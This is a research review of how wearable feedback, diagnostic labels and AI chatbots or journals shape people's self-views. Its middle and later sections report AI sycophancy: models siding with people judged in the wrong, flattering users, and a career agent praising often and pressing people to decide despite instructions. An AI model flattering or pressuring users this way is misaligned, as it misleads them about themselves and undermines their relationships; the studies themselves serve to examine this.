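Wearable devices give feedback that looks like a measurement. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), Gavriloff and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that appeared to measure their sleep. At their usual rising time, the watch gave 32 of them a false report of poor sleep and the other 31 a false report of good sleep. By evening, those told they had slept poorly felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more sleepy or fatigued (d = 0.55) than those told they had slept well, but the two groups did about equally well on a test of sustained attention.

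So a false report can make someone feel impaired without measurably affecting their performance. The experiment had no group with accurate reports, so it cannot separate the effect of bad reports from that of good ones. Mood and alertness rose more during the morning in the group with good reports, which suggests that some of the difference came from encouragement. An earlier experiment, *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005), also gave people with insomnia false reports about their sleep and found effects in the same direction.

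*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) found no detectable effect from a single bad score. This pilot study is especially relevant to journals because the score supposedly came from people's own diaries. Fifty-four people who considered themselves good sleepers recorded their sleep for a week, then received a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100 by email. Over the following week, the two groups did not differ in how long they reported sleeping or how much their minds raced at bedtime.

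Good sleepers may have enough confidence in their sleep to ignore a bad score. But many of the participants may not have been good sleepers, since they averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire where scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. The researchers also did not measure how tired people felt during the day, which is what changed in Gavriloff's experiment. With complete data from only 46 people, they could have missed a modest effect.

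The longest exposure to false feedback came in a five-week trial at Stanford University. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, analysed 162 adults who wore an Apple Watch. After a week without feedback, the watch began showing each person a step count. For 40 people the count was 40% too low, so someone who had walked 7,000 steps saw 4,200. For another 40 it was 40% too high. The rest saw accurate counts, and half of them also learned to think more positively about the exercise they already got.

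People who saw step counts that were too low scored worse on mental health (by 0.20 on a five-point scale) and self-esteem (by 0.24 on a one-item, five-point scale) than people who saw accurate counts. They also came to believe that they were too inactive for their own good, though they walked no less than before. This is one of the few false-feedback experiments to measure something close to self-concept, and the effect appeared over weeks.

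The details make the result look weaker. Most of the difference in mental health came from people with accurate counts, who improved by 0.15 points, while those with low counts fell by only 0.04, a drop that could easily be chance. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and did not correct for the many outcomes they tested. Resting heart rate rose by nearly as much in the group with flattering counts (3.6 beats a minute) as in the group with low counts (3.9), so the rise gives little support to the idea that discouraging news is bad for the body. The analysis also left out the 11 people who strongly suspected the manipulation, so it describes only those who more or less believed their watch.

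Inflated counts had almost no effect, even on whether people thought they were active enough. This and the weaker results for lowered symptoms in the Maastricht study give some reason to think that people accept unfavourable errors about their health more readily than favourable ones. However, both studies had complications, and neither tested traits such as kindness or intelligence, where people may well prefer flattering errors.

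Feedback can mislead people without being false. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Hollis and colleagues showed 64 people readings of their skin conductance, which rises with the slight sweating that accompanies both excitement and distress. One group saw the readings labelled as stress, another saw them labelled as alertness, and a third saw neither label. People judged their own emotions in line with the label they saw. Some overrode their own impressions because they thought the system could detect feelings that they could not. The same choice of words arises whenever an AI journal names the emotion in an entry, since "stressed" and "energised" might both be defensible descriptions of a busy day.

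### Why people believe it

One explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out what they feel or prefer by observing themselves as another person would. They rely on this most when, in his words, "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". A score on a screen gives them another outside clue. The theory accounts for much of the pattern in these experiments, since people accept false feedback about tension and tiredness more easily than false feedback about what they have done.

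Some people may depend on outside clues more than others. *The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD* proposes that people with obsessive-compulsive tendencies have weak access to their inner states and look for substitutes. To test this, researchers asked people to relax while watching a line on a monitor that supposedly showed their body's tension. The line actually followed a programmed path, rising in one phase and falling in the other, and the researchers checked how much people's judgments of their own relaxation followed it. If the model is right, users who check their journal's mood chart most often may also be least able to tell when the chart is wrong.

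Bertram Forer showed in 1949 that people also accept descriptions of themselves that would fit nearly anyone. He gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, gave them all the same character sketch, presented as each student's own result. He had put it together largely from an astrology book, and it included statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Such statements feel specific because people supply their own examples.

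The Forer effect makes user satisfaction a poor measure of a journal's accuracy. A summary such as "You care deeply about others but sometimes neglect your own needs" would probably please most users, whatever they had written. Critics raised the same problem with a 2010 meta-analysis by Poston and Hanson, which concluded that clients benefit from personalised discussions of their psychological test results. They pointed out that the underlying studies had not ruled out the Forer effect. A journal's maker could test for the effect by showing users their own summary alongside one generated from a stranger's journal, with names and events removed, and asking which was theirs. If users could not tell, their agreement with the summary would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

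Forer's sketch was mostly mild and partly flattering, which suggests that people believe what they would like to be true. William Swann's self-verification theory predicts otherwise for people who think badly of themselves. Swann argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes the world feel predictable. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1992, people with negative self-views tended to choose to spend time with someone who had judged them unfavourably over someone who had judged them favourably, while people with positive self-views chose the favourable judge. A user who believes they are a bad friend might therefore find a harsh summary more convincing than a kind one.

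The theory also implies that people resist feedback that contradicts a firm self-view, especially if they can argue. Swann and Hill tested this in 1982 with people who saw themselves as either dominant or submissive. A partner working for the researchers told them they seemed the opposite. Participants who could respond tried to prove the partner wrong, and their self-views changed little, while the self-views of those who could not respond changed more. Chatting with an assistant might therefore be safer in one respect than reading a weekly report, because the user can object immediately. However, an assistant that simply gives in will confirm whatever the user already believed.

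In one of the few studies with a long follow-up, feedback did not change an established belief. Nieto-Hernandez and Rubin (2008) reported on people who believed they were sensitive to mobile phone signals and had taken a test of whether they could detect one. The researchers gave each person genuine feedback once, telling 31 that they had judged correctly and 27 that they had not. Six months later, the two groups did not differ in how sensitive they thought they were or how severe their symptoms were. This result suggests that a single report has little lasting influence on someone who has already made up their mind, whether the report is right or wrong.

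### When the feedback is a diagnosis

When experimenters change a symptom score from 1 to 3, the person has to decide what the new score means, but a label such as "ADHD" or "anxious attachment" comes with an explanation, a list of other symptoms to look for, and often a community of people who share it.

People who learn how others classify them may change how they see themselves and how they act, and experts then have to revise the category to fit the changed people. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. His main example was multiple personality, a rare diagnosis that became common in North America in the 1970s and 1980s. As it spread, patients learned how someone with the condition was expected to behave, and clinicians updated their descriptions based on what they saw in those patients.

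The diarist began writing about "irritability" because a summary had used the word, which is a smaller loop of this kind. But Hacking argued from history, and the loops he described ran through clinics, books and television over decades. His account explains how a label could change a person, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

A recent experiment measured the first step, in which someone adopts a label. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) assigned 215 young adults in Toronto to a half-hour workshop on ADHD, on sleep and dreams, or on ADHD with an added lesson about expectations. None had a psychiatric diagnosis, and the researchers had excluded anyone who scored high on an ADHD screening test. Before and after the workshop, participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

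| Share scoring 3 or higher | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD workshop | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD workshop with lesson on expectations | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep workshop | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The change in belief lasted a week, but participants did not report more ADHD symptoms. They seem to have reinterpreted the same amount of forgetfulness as a sign of a disorder.

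A score of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so many of the 58% may have moved from thinking they did not have ADHD to being unsure. A few of the self-diagnoses that Sandra and colleagues call false may have been correct, because the study included people who scored up to 17 on a test whose usual cut-off for risk is 14. The workshop ended with an exercise in which participants wrote about whether they related to the symptoms and whether these might mean they had ADHD, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the writing. The combined effect is the relevant one for an AI journal, which can both explain a condition and ask users to find it in their own lives.

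The added ten-minute lesson explained that negative expectations can lead healthy people to see normal experiences as symptoms. In the writing exercise, participants were then asked to consider other causes. Within a week, this group was no longer distinguishable from the one that had learned about sleep. Sandra and colleagues suggest adapting the lesson for chatbots, though they have tested it only in a classroom.

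They also review similar experiments on other conditions. People who read a broad definition of trauma became more likely to call a mildly distressing experience of their own traumatic, and people who saw posts that normalised anxiety disorders became more likely to think they had one. Neither group became more anxious. But some participants in other studies have reported symptoms after researchers taught them about conditions that do not exist or are in doubt, such as sensitivity to electromagnetic fields. The evidence that labels change beliefs is thus more consistent than the evidence that labels make people feel worse.

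To study longer-term effects, researchers have mostly had to observe labels that people gave themselves. Ahuvia and colleagues (2024) found that American college students who labelled themselves as depressed felt less able to control their depression, and coped with it less well, than students with similar symptoms who did not use the label. The label may have discouraged them, or students who felt unable to control their low mood may have reasonably concluded that they were depressed.

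Labels can also lead people to seek treatment. For six months, Schomerus and colleagues (2019) followed people in Germany who had untreated mental health problems, mostly depression. Those who recognised their problem as a mental illness were more likely to see a need for help, and seeing that need predicted whether they sought it. Sandra and colleagues note that awareness campaigns are associated with less stigma and more help-seeking, although they did not measure help-seeking in their own trial. Adults who receive a late diagnosis of ADHD or autism often describe relief, because the diagnosis gives them a kinder and more useful label than the ones they had used about themselves for years, such as "lazy" or "difficult".

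Even a correct label can do harm. In a 1978 study, Haynes, Sackett and colleagues screened Canadian steelworkers for high blood pressure, which usually causes no symptoms. The men who learned that they had it took much more sick leave the following year, whether or not they had started treatment. They appear to have begun to think of themselves as ill. Screening also gave them access to effective drugs, whereas a journaling tool that suggests a disorder cannot treat it or confirm that the suggestion is right.

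### From planted errors to mistaken summaries

Mistakes in a journal summary could be harder to catch than the planted errors. Merckelbach's students had given a specific number a short time earlier and could, in principle, have remembered it. A user who is told "You often feel overlooked at work" has no single original statement to compare it with, and would have to reread a month of entries and decide how many count as feeling overlooked. The user does at least have the entries, whereas the students could not look back at their original checklists.

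The size of an error also matters. In the film experiment, the alterations people corrected were larger on average than those they accepted (60 millimetres against 49, on a 96-millimetre scale). A user will soon reject a summary that invents a divorce, but may not notice one that makes a hard month sound slightly worse than it was. Slight overstatement also seems the more likely error when software has to compress thousands of words into a few sentences. The Maastricht program was right about four symptoms out of six. An assistant that is right far more often gives its user less reason to check, so small errors may be even more likely to go unnoticed.

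Experimenters also planted their errors at random, while an assistant's errors may follow a pattern. If it exaggerates a user's anxiety once because of how they write, it may do so every week. The user might eventually notice the mistake, or might take the repetition as confirmation. These experiments can't show which is more likely, because the symptom and memory studies gave people false feedback only once.

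Deliberately misleading journal users for months would be hard to justify, but researchers could study overstatement without lying to anyone. They could write two defensible summaries of the same entries and randomly assign users to read one. One summary would use the user's own words ("tired on four days"), and the other would use stronger ones ("ongoing fatigue"). Researchers could ask users how often they had been tired, before the summary and again several weeks later, to see whether the wording had changed what they believed.

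The largest gap in this research is how long a belief based on false feedback would last in someone who never learns of the error. The symptom studies followed people for about a week at most, and Zahrt's participants saw false step counts for four weeks before the researchers told them the truth.

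## Experiments on self-image after talking with a chatbot

In the false-feedback experiments, people received information about themselves from a screen or an experimenter. A chatbot can also change how people see themselves without describing them. Someone who talks to a cheerful, patient assistant might come away feeling more cheerful and patient. Someone who describes a quarrel and is told they did nothing wrong might think better of their conduct. Someone who reads an AI's more hopeful version of their diary entry might start telling the story that way. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, mostly in single sessions with general-purpose models rather than AI journals.

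### Taking on the model's traits

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether people come to see themselves as more like the chatbot they talk to. Ninety-two American adults rated themselves on 20 traits, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about nine minutes, and rated themselves again. Twelve traits were positive, such as generous and enthusiastic, and eight were negative, such as cranky and vain. Half the participants chose from a list of personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and the other half from a list of impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

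The idea came from research on pairs of people. Welker and colleagues found in 2024 that two people's views of themselves grow more alike during even one short conversation.

To measure the model's traits, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They then calculated how far each person was from the model:

distance = the gap between the person's rating and the model's on trait 1 + the gap on trait 2 + … + the gap on trait 20

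Each rating runs from 0 to 1, so the distance can range from 0 (identical) to 20. GPT-4o gave itself 0.785 for cheerful and 0.133 for cranky. A person who answered 0.40 and 0.30 would be 0.385 away on cheerful and 0.167 away on cranky, adding 0.552 to their distance.

Among people who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832 (d = −0.216, a small effect). Per trait, the gap shrank from about 21 points out of 100 to about 19. Among people who discussed impersonal topics, the average distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, which was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons but not after. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026).

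Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 (72%) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that most people were unaware of the influence, but few people would notice a shift of two points on a 100-point slider. Ratings also changed a good deal between the two questionnaires. Across all participants, the changes added up to 1.568 on the same scale, and the net movement towards the model was about a sixth of that.

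### A closer match or a better mood?

GPT-4o's self-ratings were high on the good traits and low on every fault. Anyone who felt better about themselves after the conversation would therefore have moved closer to those ratings, whether or not GPT-4o's personality had influenced them.

The personal topics made this quite likely. They included what people were most grateful for, an accomplishment they were proud of and the best gift they had ever received. No group answered these questions on paper or went without a conversation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of recalling happy memories for nine minutes.

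The average ratings in the paper's appendix allow a partial test of the two explanations. On 16 of the 20 traits, GPT-4o gave itself a better score than the participants gave themselves, so both explanations predict that people's ratings would improve. On the other four, GPT-4o gave itself a lower score, so people's ratings should have fallen if they were taking on its traits and risen if they simply felt better about themselves.

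| Trait (0–100) | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two ratings rose and two fell, none by more than two points. These averages combine both groups, and the changes are too small to favour either explanation. Ratings for all eight faults fell, most of all for "hot-tempered", from 28.8 to 22.5. One would expect this if people had cheered up, but also if they were becoming more like GPT-4o.

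A chatbot with a less appealing personality would be a much better test. If people who talked to a disorganised, cranky assistant then rated themselves as less organised and crankier, a good mood could not explain the change. Li and colleagues used only the model's default personality. They also chose traits that earlier research had found likely to change during short interactions, so the result may overstate how easily self-concept shifts in general.

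The study's most worrying claim is that participants became more alike. In the personal group, the average distance between two participants fell from 5.319 to 5.065. Li and colleagues argue that if this happened to millions of people using the same model, it could reduce the variety in how people see themselves.

The analysis compared 1,035 pairs formed from only 46 people. Each person belongs to 45 pairs, so a change in one person's answers alters 45 data points. The statistical test treated the pairs as independent, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. A general improvement in mood could also have made people's ratings more alike, because those who already rated a fault at zero could not go lower while other people's ratings fell.

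The researchers did not contact participants again. They describe the shift as short-term, and suggest that repeated conversations might make it accumulate.

### A change in values that faded within minutes

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did check whether a shift lasted, although they measured people's values instead of their traits. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, the writer had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy to live. After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with various priorities and rated how much each person was like them, from 1 to 6.

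Of the 200 participants, 150 first talked through the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. Every conversation opened with the same neutral question, so the chatbot could not begin by agreeing with an opinion the participant had already given.

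The outcome measured was the balance between values that serve one's own interests, such as success and independence, and values that concern other people, such as tradition and helping others. Right after the chat, this balance had shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the reading group (d between 0.37 and 0.51). The three chatbots had similar effects. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and status, while ratings for concern about others barely changed.

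Everyone then handled the third dilemma without AI, which took about six minutes. By the end, the difference between the chat groups and the reading group had almost disappeared (between −0.06 and 0.08 points). About a third of the narrowing came from the reading group's scores, which were still rising slowly, and the rest came from the chat groups' scores falling.

If the experiment had stopped after the second questionnaire, as Li's did, ten minutes with a chatbot would have seemed to change what people care about. Changes in trait ratings might fade just as quickly, but these results cannot show that. The third dilemma may have replaced the thoughts left over from the second. All three dilemmas also belonged to strangers, and a conversation about one's own life might stay in mind for longer. Chatting took about four minutes more than reading, so the original shift may partly reflect extra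 time spent thinking.

Other effects of chatbots have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. Most reflective assistants have no such instruction, but a weekly report that repeats the same point about someone might work more like the persuasive chatbot than the neutral one.

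Participants also borrowed the chatbot's language. The researchers compared each person's written advice with their own chat and with someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the chat was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own chat. The diarist similarly borrowed the word "irritability".

This borrowing did not make participants' advice more alike, because the chats had diverged. Their value priorities did not detectably converge either, though the averages had moved in the same direction. So a chatbot can shift many people in the same direction without making them more alike, which is another reason to be cautious about Li's finding on similarity.

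### Being agreed with

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It could change how people see themselves regardless of the traits the model displays. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. They tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

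The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot validated what some people had done and disapproved of what others had done. Those it validated rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26), or about 25%. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75), or about 10%. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gave the same estimate for how right people felt.

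In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Validation had a larger effect here, raising their sense of being right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. They may have been easier to sway because they had no memories of the dispute to weigh against the reply. That explanation fits the false-feedback finding that people are hard to mislead about their own conduct.

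The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Similarly, an AI journal that fairly summarizes the user's side of a quarrel, with no information about the other side, might reassure them that they were right even if it doesn't praise them.

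Validation had about the same effect whether the chatbot sounded warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI, so changing the tone or the perceived source did not help. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and people who had used it were about 13% more willing to use it again, but their approval, like that of the people who read Forer's character sketches, was a poor guide to accuracy.

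A chatbot's agreement can affect how people rate their own traits, as well as whether they think they were right in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. The agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. They also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants seem to have thought better of themselves because a chatbot confirmed their political opinions.

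Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because they felt validated, but became more certain because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Cheng's results are consistent with this. A friendly tone made no difference to how right people felt, and sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This suggests that toning down the compliments would not be enough, because an assistant with a dry tone could still mislead its user by leaving things out. This matters for summaries, since choosing what to leave out is a large part of writing one.

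Agreement is persuasive partly because it looks like evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming reply whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. Suppose a person is 60% sure that they handled a quarrel well, and assumes that an assistant would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were not. On that assumption, the assistant's agreement should make them about 82% sure (0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82). But if the assistant would actually have agreed 90% of the time either way, its reply contained no information and they should still be 60% sure.

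These experiments found that people judged themselves too kindly, while the research on rumination was mostly about people judging themselves too harshly. Sycophancy could in principle cause either. If someone writes "I'm a terrible friend", a sycophantic chatbot might reassure them or agree with them, whether or not the criticism is accurate. Cheng's team counts unwarranted reassurance as sycophancy, but none of these experiments tested a chatbot that agreed with people's criticisms of themselves. Swann's theory suggests people would find such agreement convincing.

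There is less evidence about repeated use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that discussing personal dilemmas with sycophantic AI over several weeks consistently made people feel good at the time. However, participants showed no increase in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that they might be wrong, and did not feel more connected to the people in their lives. The absence of these benefits does not establish whether weeks of agreement give people a lastingly inflated view of themselves.

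### Having one's story rewritten

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied software that directly changes a person's account of an event. The tool was based on cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which people replace a harsh interpretation with a more balanced one. Twenty-eight participants wrote about a recent stressful experience, using a prompt adapted from Pennebaker's expressive writing instructions. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, as if the participant were speaking. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the sessions took place in the summer of 2024, so newer models may be better at matching a person's style.

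| Rating | Average change after reading the rewrite | Share of participants who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1–5) | −0.61 | 61% |
| Intensity of emotion (1–10) | −1.39 | 75% |
| The text is true to who I am now (1–5) | −1.29 | 68% |
| The text is my own (1–5) | −1.93 | 79% |
| The text is true to who I want to be (1–5) | +0.61 | 54% |

Most participants felt less bad after reading the rewrite, but also found it less authentic and less their own. Positive emotion hardly changed.

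The study had no comparison group, which affects some results more than others. Participants first rated their emotions just after writing about something stressful. Earlier trials found that distress rises at that point, so it might have fallen even if they had read something else. It is also unsurprising that they felt less ownership of the rewrite than of the text they had just written. The lower rating for being true to their current selves is more informative, because the rewrite was supposed to describe the same events and keep their style. Twenty-seven of the 28 participants were graduate students, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis.

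The interviews help explain the ratings. One participant wanted to convey how tense she had been until the last moment, and complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts". Another could not visit his family because of his visa, and dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". A third said that so much positivity made his dark side seem darker.

Other participants found something useful in the new version. One woman had been struggling with a past relationship, and the rewrite used the word "beneficial". She said she had never thought about the relationship in those terms. This small change in her self-understanding depended on a single word from the software.

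Participants disagreed about the first-person voice. Some said it made the suggestions feel like their own thoughts, and so easier to accept. Others felt that the software was impersonating them. One participant objected to a first-person sentence that committed her to embracing her identity, because she was not confident enough to say that about herself. Several said they would welcome the same ideas if the software addressed them as "you".

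The participants did not describe the event again a week or a month later, so the study cannot show whether the rewrite changed the story they tell. Many of the rewrites were easy to recognise as someone else's work, so the participants' discomfort may have protected them from adopting the new version, as noticing an altered score seems to have protected Merckelbach's students.

If that is right, making the rewrites feel more authentic could also make them more influential. Yang and colleagues recommend that future tools learn the user's tone, offer several versions and let people edit them. Choosing and editing would give people more control over the result, but matching their tone might give them less, because it would remove the clue to which words are not theirs.

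### Telling the three influences apart

One conversation can involve all three influences. GPT-4o, whose traits Li's participants seemed to take on, also endorsed the wrongdoers in the disputes that Cheng's team used for its imagined conflicts. Perhaps Li's participants thought better of themselves because the chatbot responded approvingly to their stories. Li and colleagues found that only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits, so explicit judgments such as "you are generous" probably didn't cause the shift, but a chatbot can praise someone's proudest moment without naming a trait.

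The influences should have different effects on the diarist who snapped at their partner, and researchers could test for each one separately.

| Influence | What would change for the diarist | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on the model's traits | They see themselves as calmer in general, even if the conversation was about something else | Vary the chatbot's personality and keep the amount of praise the same |
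| Being agreed with | They feel more justified about that evening, and perhaps about themselves | Keep the personality the same and vary how often the chatbot agrees, with a group that has no conversation |
| Having the story rewritten | They later describe the evening differently, for example as a story about their mother | Give some people an AI rewrite, have others revise the entry themselves, and ask everyone to retell the event a month later |

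The last of these tests would suit an AI journal particularly well, because the app already has the original entry, which can be compared with the retelling.

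## Trials of AI journals

Few researchers have compared an AI journal with writing the same amount without AI, which is needed to isolate the AI's effect. In one of the two most informative trials, suggestions based on good memories may have eased depression slightly. In the other, an AI interviewer left people a little less settled about their careers than a plain form did.

### Suggestions drawn from good memories

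Resonance is an experimental journal from the MIT Media Lab that responds to each entry by suggesting something pleasant to do. The user describes an event from the past 24 hours. The software finds the five most similar earlier entries and picks a positive emotion to aim for. GPT-4 then suggests an activity, quoting happy moments from those entries. For example, if someone who has written about a camping trip and their grandfather's telescope now mentions a space documentary, it might suggest a stargazing picnic. The user spends 30 seconds imagining the activity and then describes what they pictured.

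Zulfikar, Chiaravalloti and colleagues (2025), in *Resonance*, randomly assigned people to this journal or to the same journal without the suggestions and the imagining. Everyone had to write once a day for two weeks. The analysis covers the 55 of 71 participants who finished, 28 with AI and 27 without.

Both groups began with an average depression score of 6.11 out of 24, in the mild range. Afterwards the average was 4.96 with AI and 6.14 without. The researchers report a significant fall with AI and no significant change without it, but that does not show that the groups differed. The gap of 1.18 points is a small effect size, about 0.25. If the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.4 to 2.8, so chance could explain it. The 16 dropouts were mostly people who had not kept up the daily entries, and some may have found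 the suggestions irritating.

Immediately after writing, people who used the plain journal showed a significant rise in positive mood, from 3.30 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, compared with a rise from 3.12 to 3.17 with the AI journal. According to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Resonance*, the tool increased daily positive mood. The paper supports a narrower claim, that mood rose more when people said they were likely to act on the tool's suggestion. They answered that question at about the same time as they rated their mood, so people who already felt better may have been more willing to say yes. Nobody checked whether they did the suggested activities.

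Zulfikar and colleagues compare this pattern to expressive writing, in which people feel worse at first and benefit later. The comparison seems weak, because their participants imagined pleasant activities, such as picnics, instead of confronting a trauma. Only the AI group had the extra task of imagining a pleasant future and writing about it. A control group that made up its own activities to imagine would show whether the AI was needed.

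The trial did not measure rumination or users' beliefs about themselves. The closest it came was asking users whether the references to old entries had made it harder to get over difficult memories, and they tended to disagree. The designers had tried to prevent this problem by steering the software away from unhappy memories, and its suggestions contained about an eighth as many negative emotion words as the entries did. One participant found the suggestions "considerably better when responding to a positive memory", which is a limitation if people use the tool mostly on bad days.

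### The same questions from a chatbot and a form

The trial that comes closest to testing self-understanding, by Soh and colleagues, studied how young adults think about their careers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial's results and analyses all 17,930 conversation turns.

The larger of the trial's two studies recruited 277 people, aged about 25 on average, from an online panel, and 224 completed it. Over four days, they chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Some did this in conversation with GPT-4o, while the others answered nearly identical questions on a form and summarised their own themes. People in both groups wrote about 1,400 words, so the amount of writing cannot explain the differences between the groups.

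By the end, participants who had talked to the AI were less committed to their career plans, identified with them less, and had slightly more doubts than those who had used the form. They also reported less sense of meaning and purpose, and their mood had improved less from day to day. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. All these differences were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.08 or less, except for the one-month result, which was 0.13. An earlier study with 165 students found no significant differences between the formats.

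If these results hold up, this AI made people's accounts of where they were going less fixed. It is hard to judge whether that helped them. The programme aimed for commitment, but a 25-year-old who keeps an open mind for another month may choose better. A career plan is also only one part of a person's story, and the agent had no old labels to repeat from outside the four sessions.

In the transcripts, the agent restated or interpreted people's words in 84% of its turns and praised or reassured them in 52%, although it had been instructed not to be overly agreeable. It had also been instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of turns. It praised people about as often after minimal answers as after thoughtful ones.

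The agent praised people in 24% to 73% of its turns, depending on the person, and the amount of praise was unrelated to any result once the researchers accounted for how doubtful people had been at the start. This is some reassurance about flattery, though everyone received a fair amount of praise. The researchers also could not judge whether the agent was endorsing bad plans, the kind of sycophancy that Cheng's experiments tested.

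Pressure to decide was a more plausible explanation. The form asked for each decision once, but the agent almost always asked again when someone said they wanted to combine two options or did not know. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded those commitments less firmly than any others. Participants who received more demands to decide had more doubts at the end (standardised coefficient 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). This was the only one of 32 such tests that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

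Undecided people would prompt more repeated questions, and might have ended up doubtful even without them. Nepal and colleagues adjusted for earlier doubt, but the adjustment may be incomplete. They also predicted that people under more pressure would keep more careers open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but the results supported neither prediction. Pressure to decide is therefore a plausible explanation, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

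When asked how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, about two thirds of the 106 people who answered described no change. One wrote that it had "just reaffirmed things I already knew".

Two smaller experiments also compared AI with unaided reflection. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), 36 people spent a week on an exercise that involved writing to their future selves. Some wrote the reply themselves, while others received a letter from, or chatted with, an AI playing the future self. The benefits for career self-concept were comparable, but a study this small could easily have missed a difference. *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026) studied 111 Chinese university students. AI guidance improved their clarity about their values and their sense of authenticity and agency, while questionnaire prompts improved wise reasoning. This is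 a rare positive result for self-understanding, but it comes from a brief conference abstract, and people can feel clearer about their values without understanding them more accurately.

### Prompts based on phone data

MindScape, an app from Dartmouth College, uses what people write along with data on their sleep, movement, calls, conversations and app use. GPT-4 turns the behavioural data into journal prompts. *Contextual AI Journaling* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as "Your running routine has really taken off! How's that influencing your day?"

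People can dismiss a mistake in a prompt like this more easily than one in a summary of their feelings, because they know whether they have been running. Other prompts are riskier, such as one that tells the user their sleep pattern has shifted and asks whether this could be affecting their energy and focus. If the sensor is wrong, that prompt might itself make the user tired, as with Gavriloff's false sleep reports.

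*MindScape Study* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) tested the MindScape app with 20 students for eight weeks. Positive mood rose by 7%, while negative mood fell by 11% and loneliness by 6%. Scores on a short 12-point questionnaire about anxiety and depression fell by about 0.25 points a week, which would add up to roughly two points over the study. Students also scored higher on mindfulness and self-reflection.

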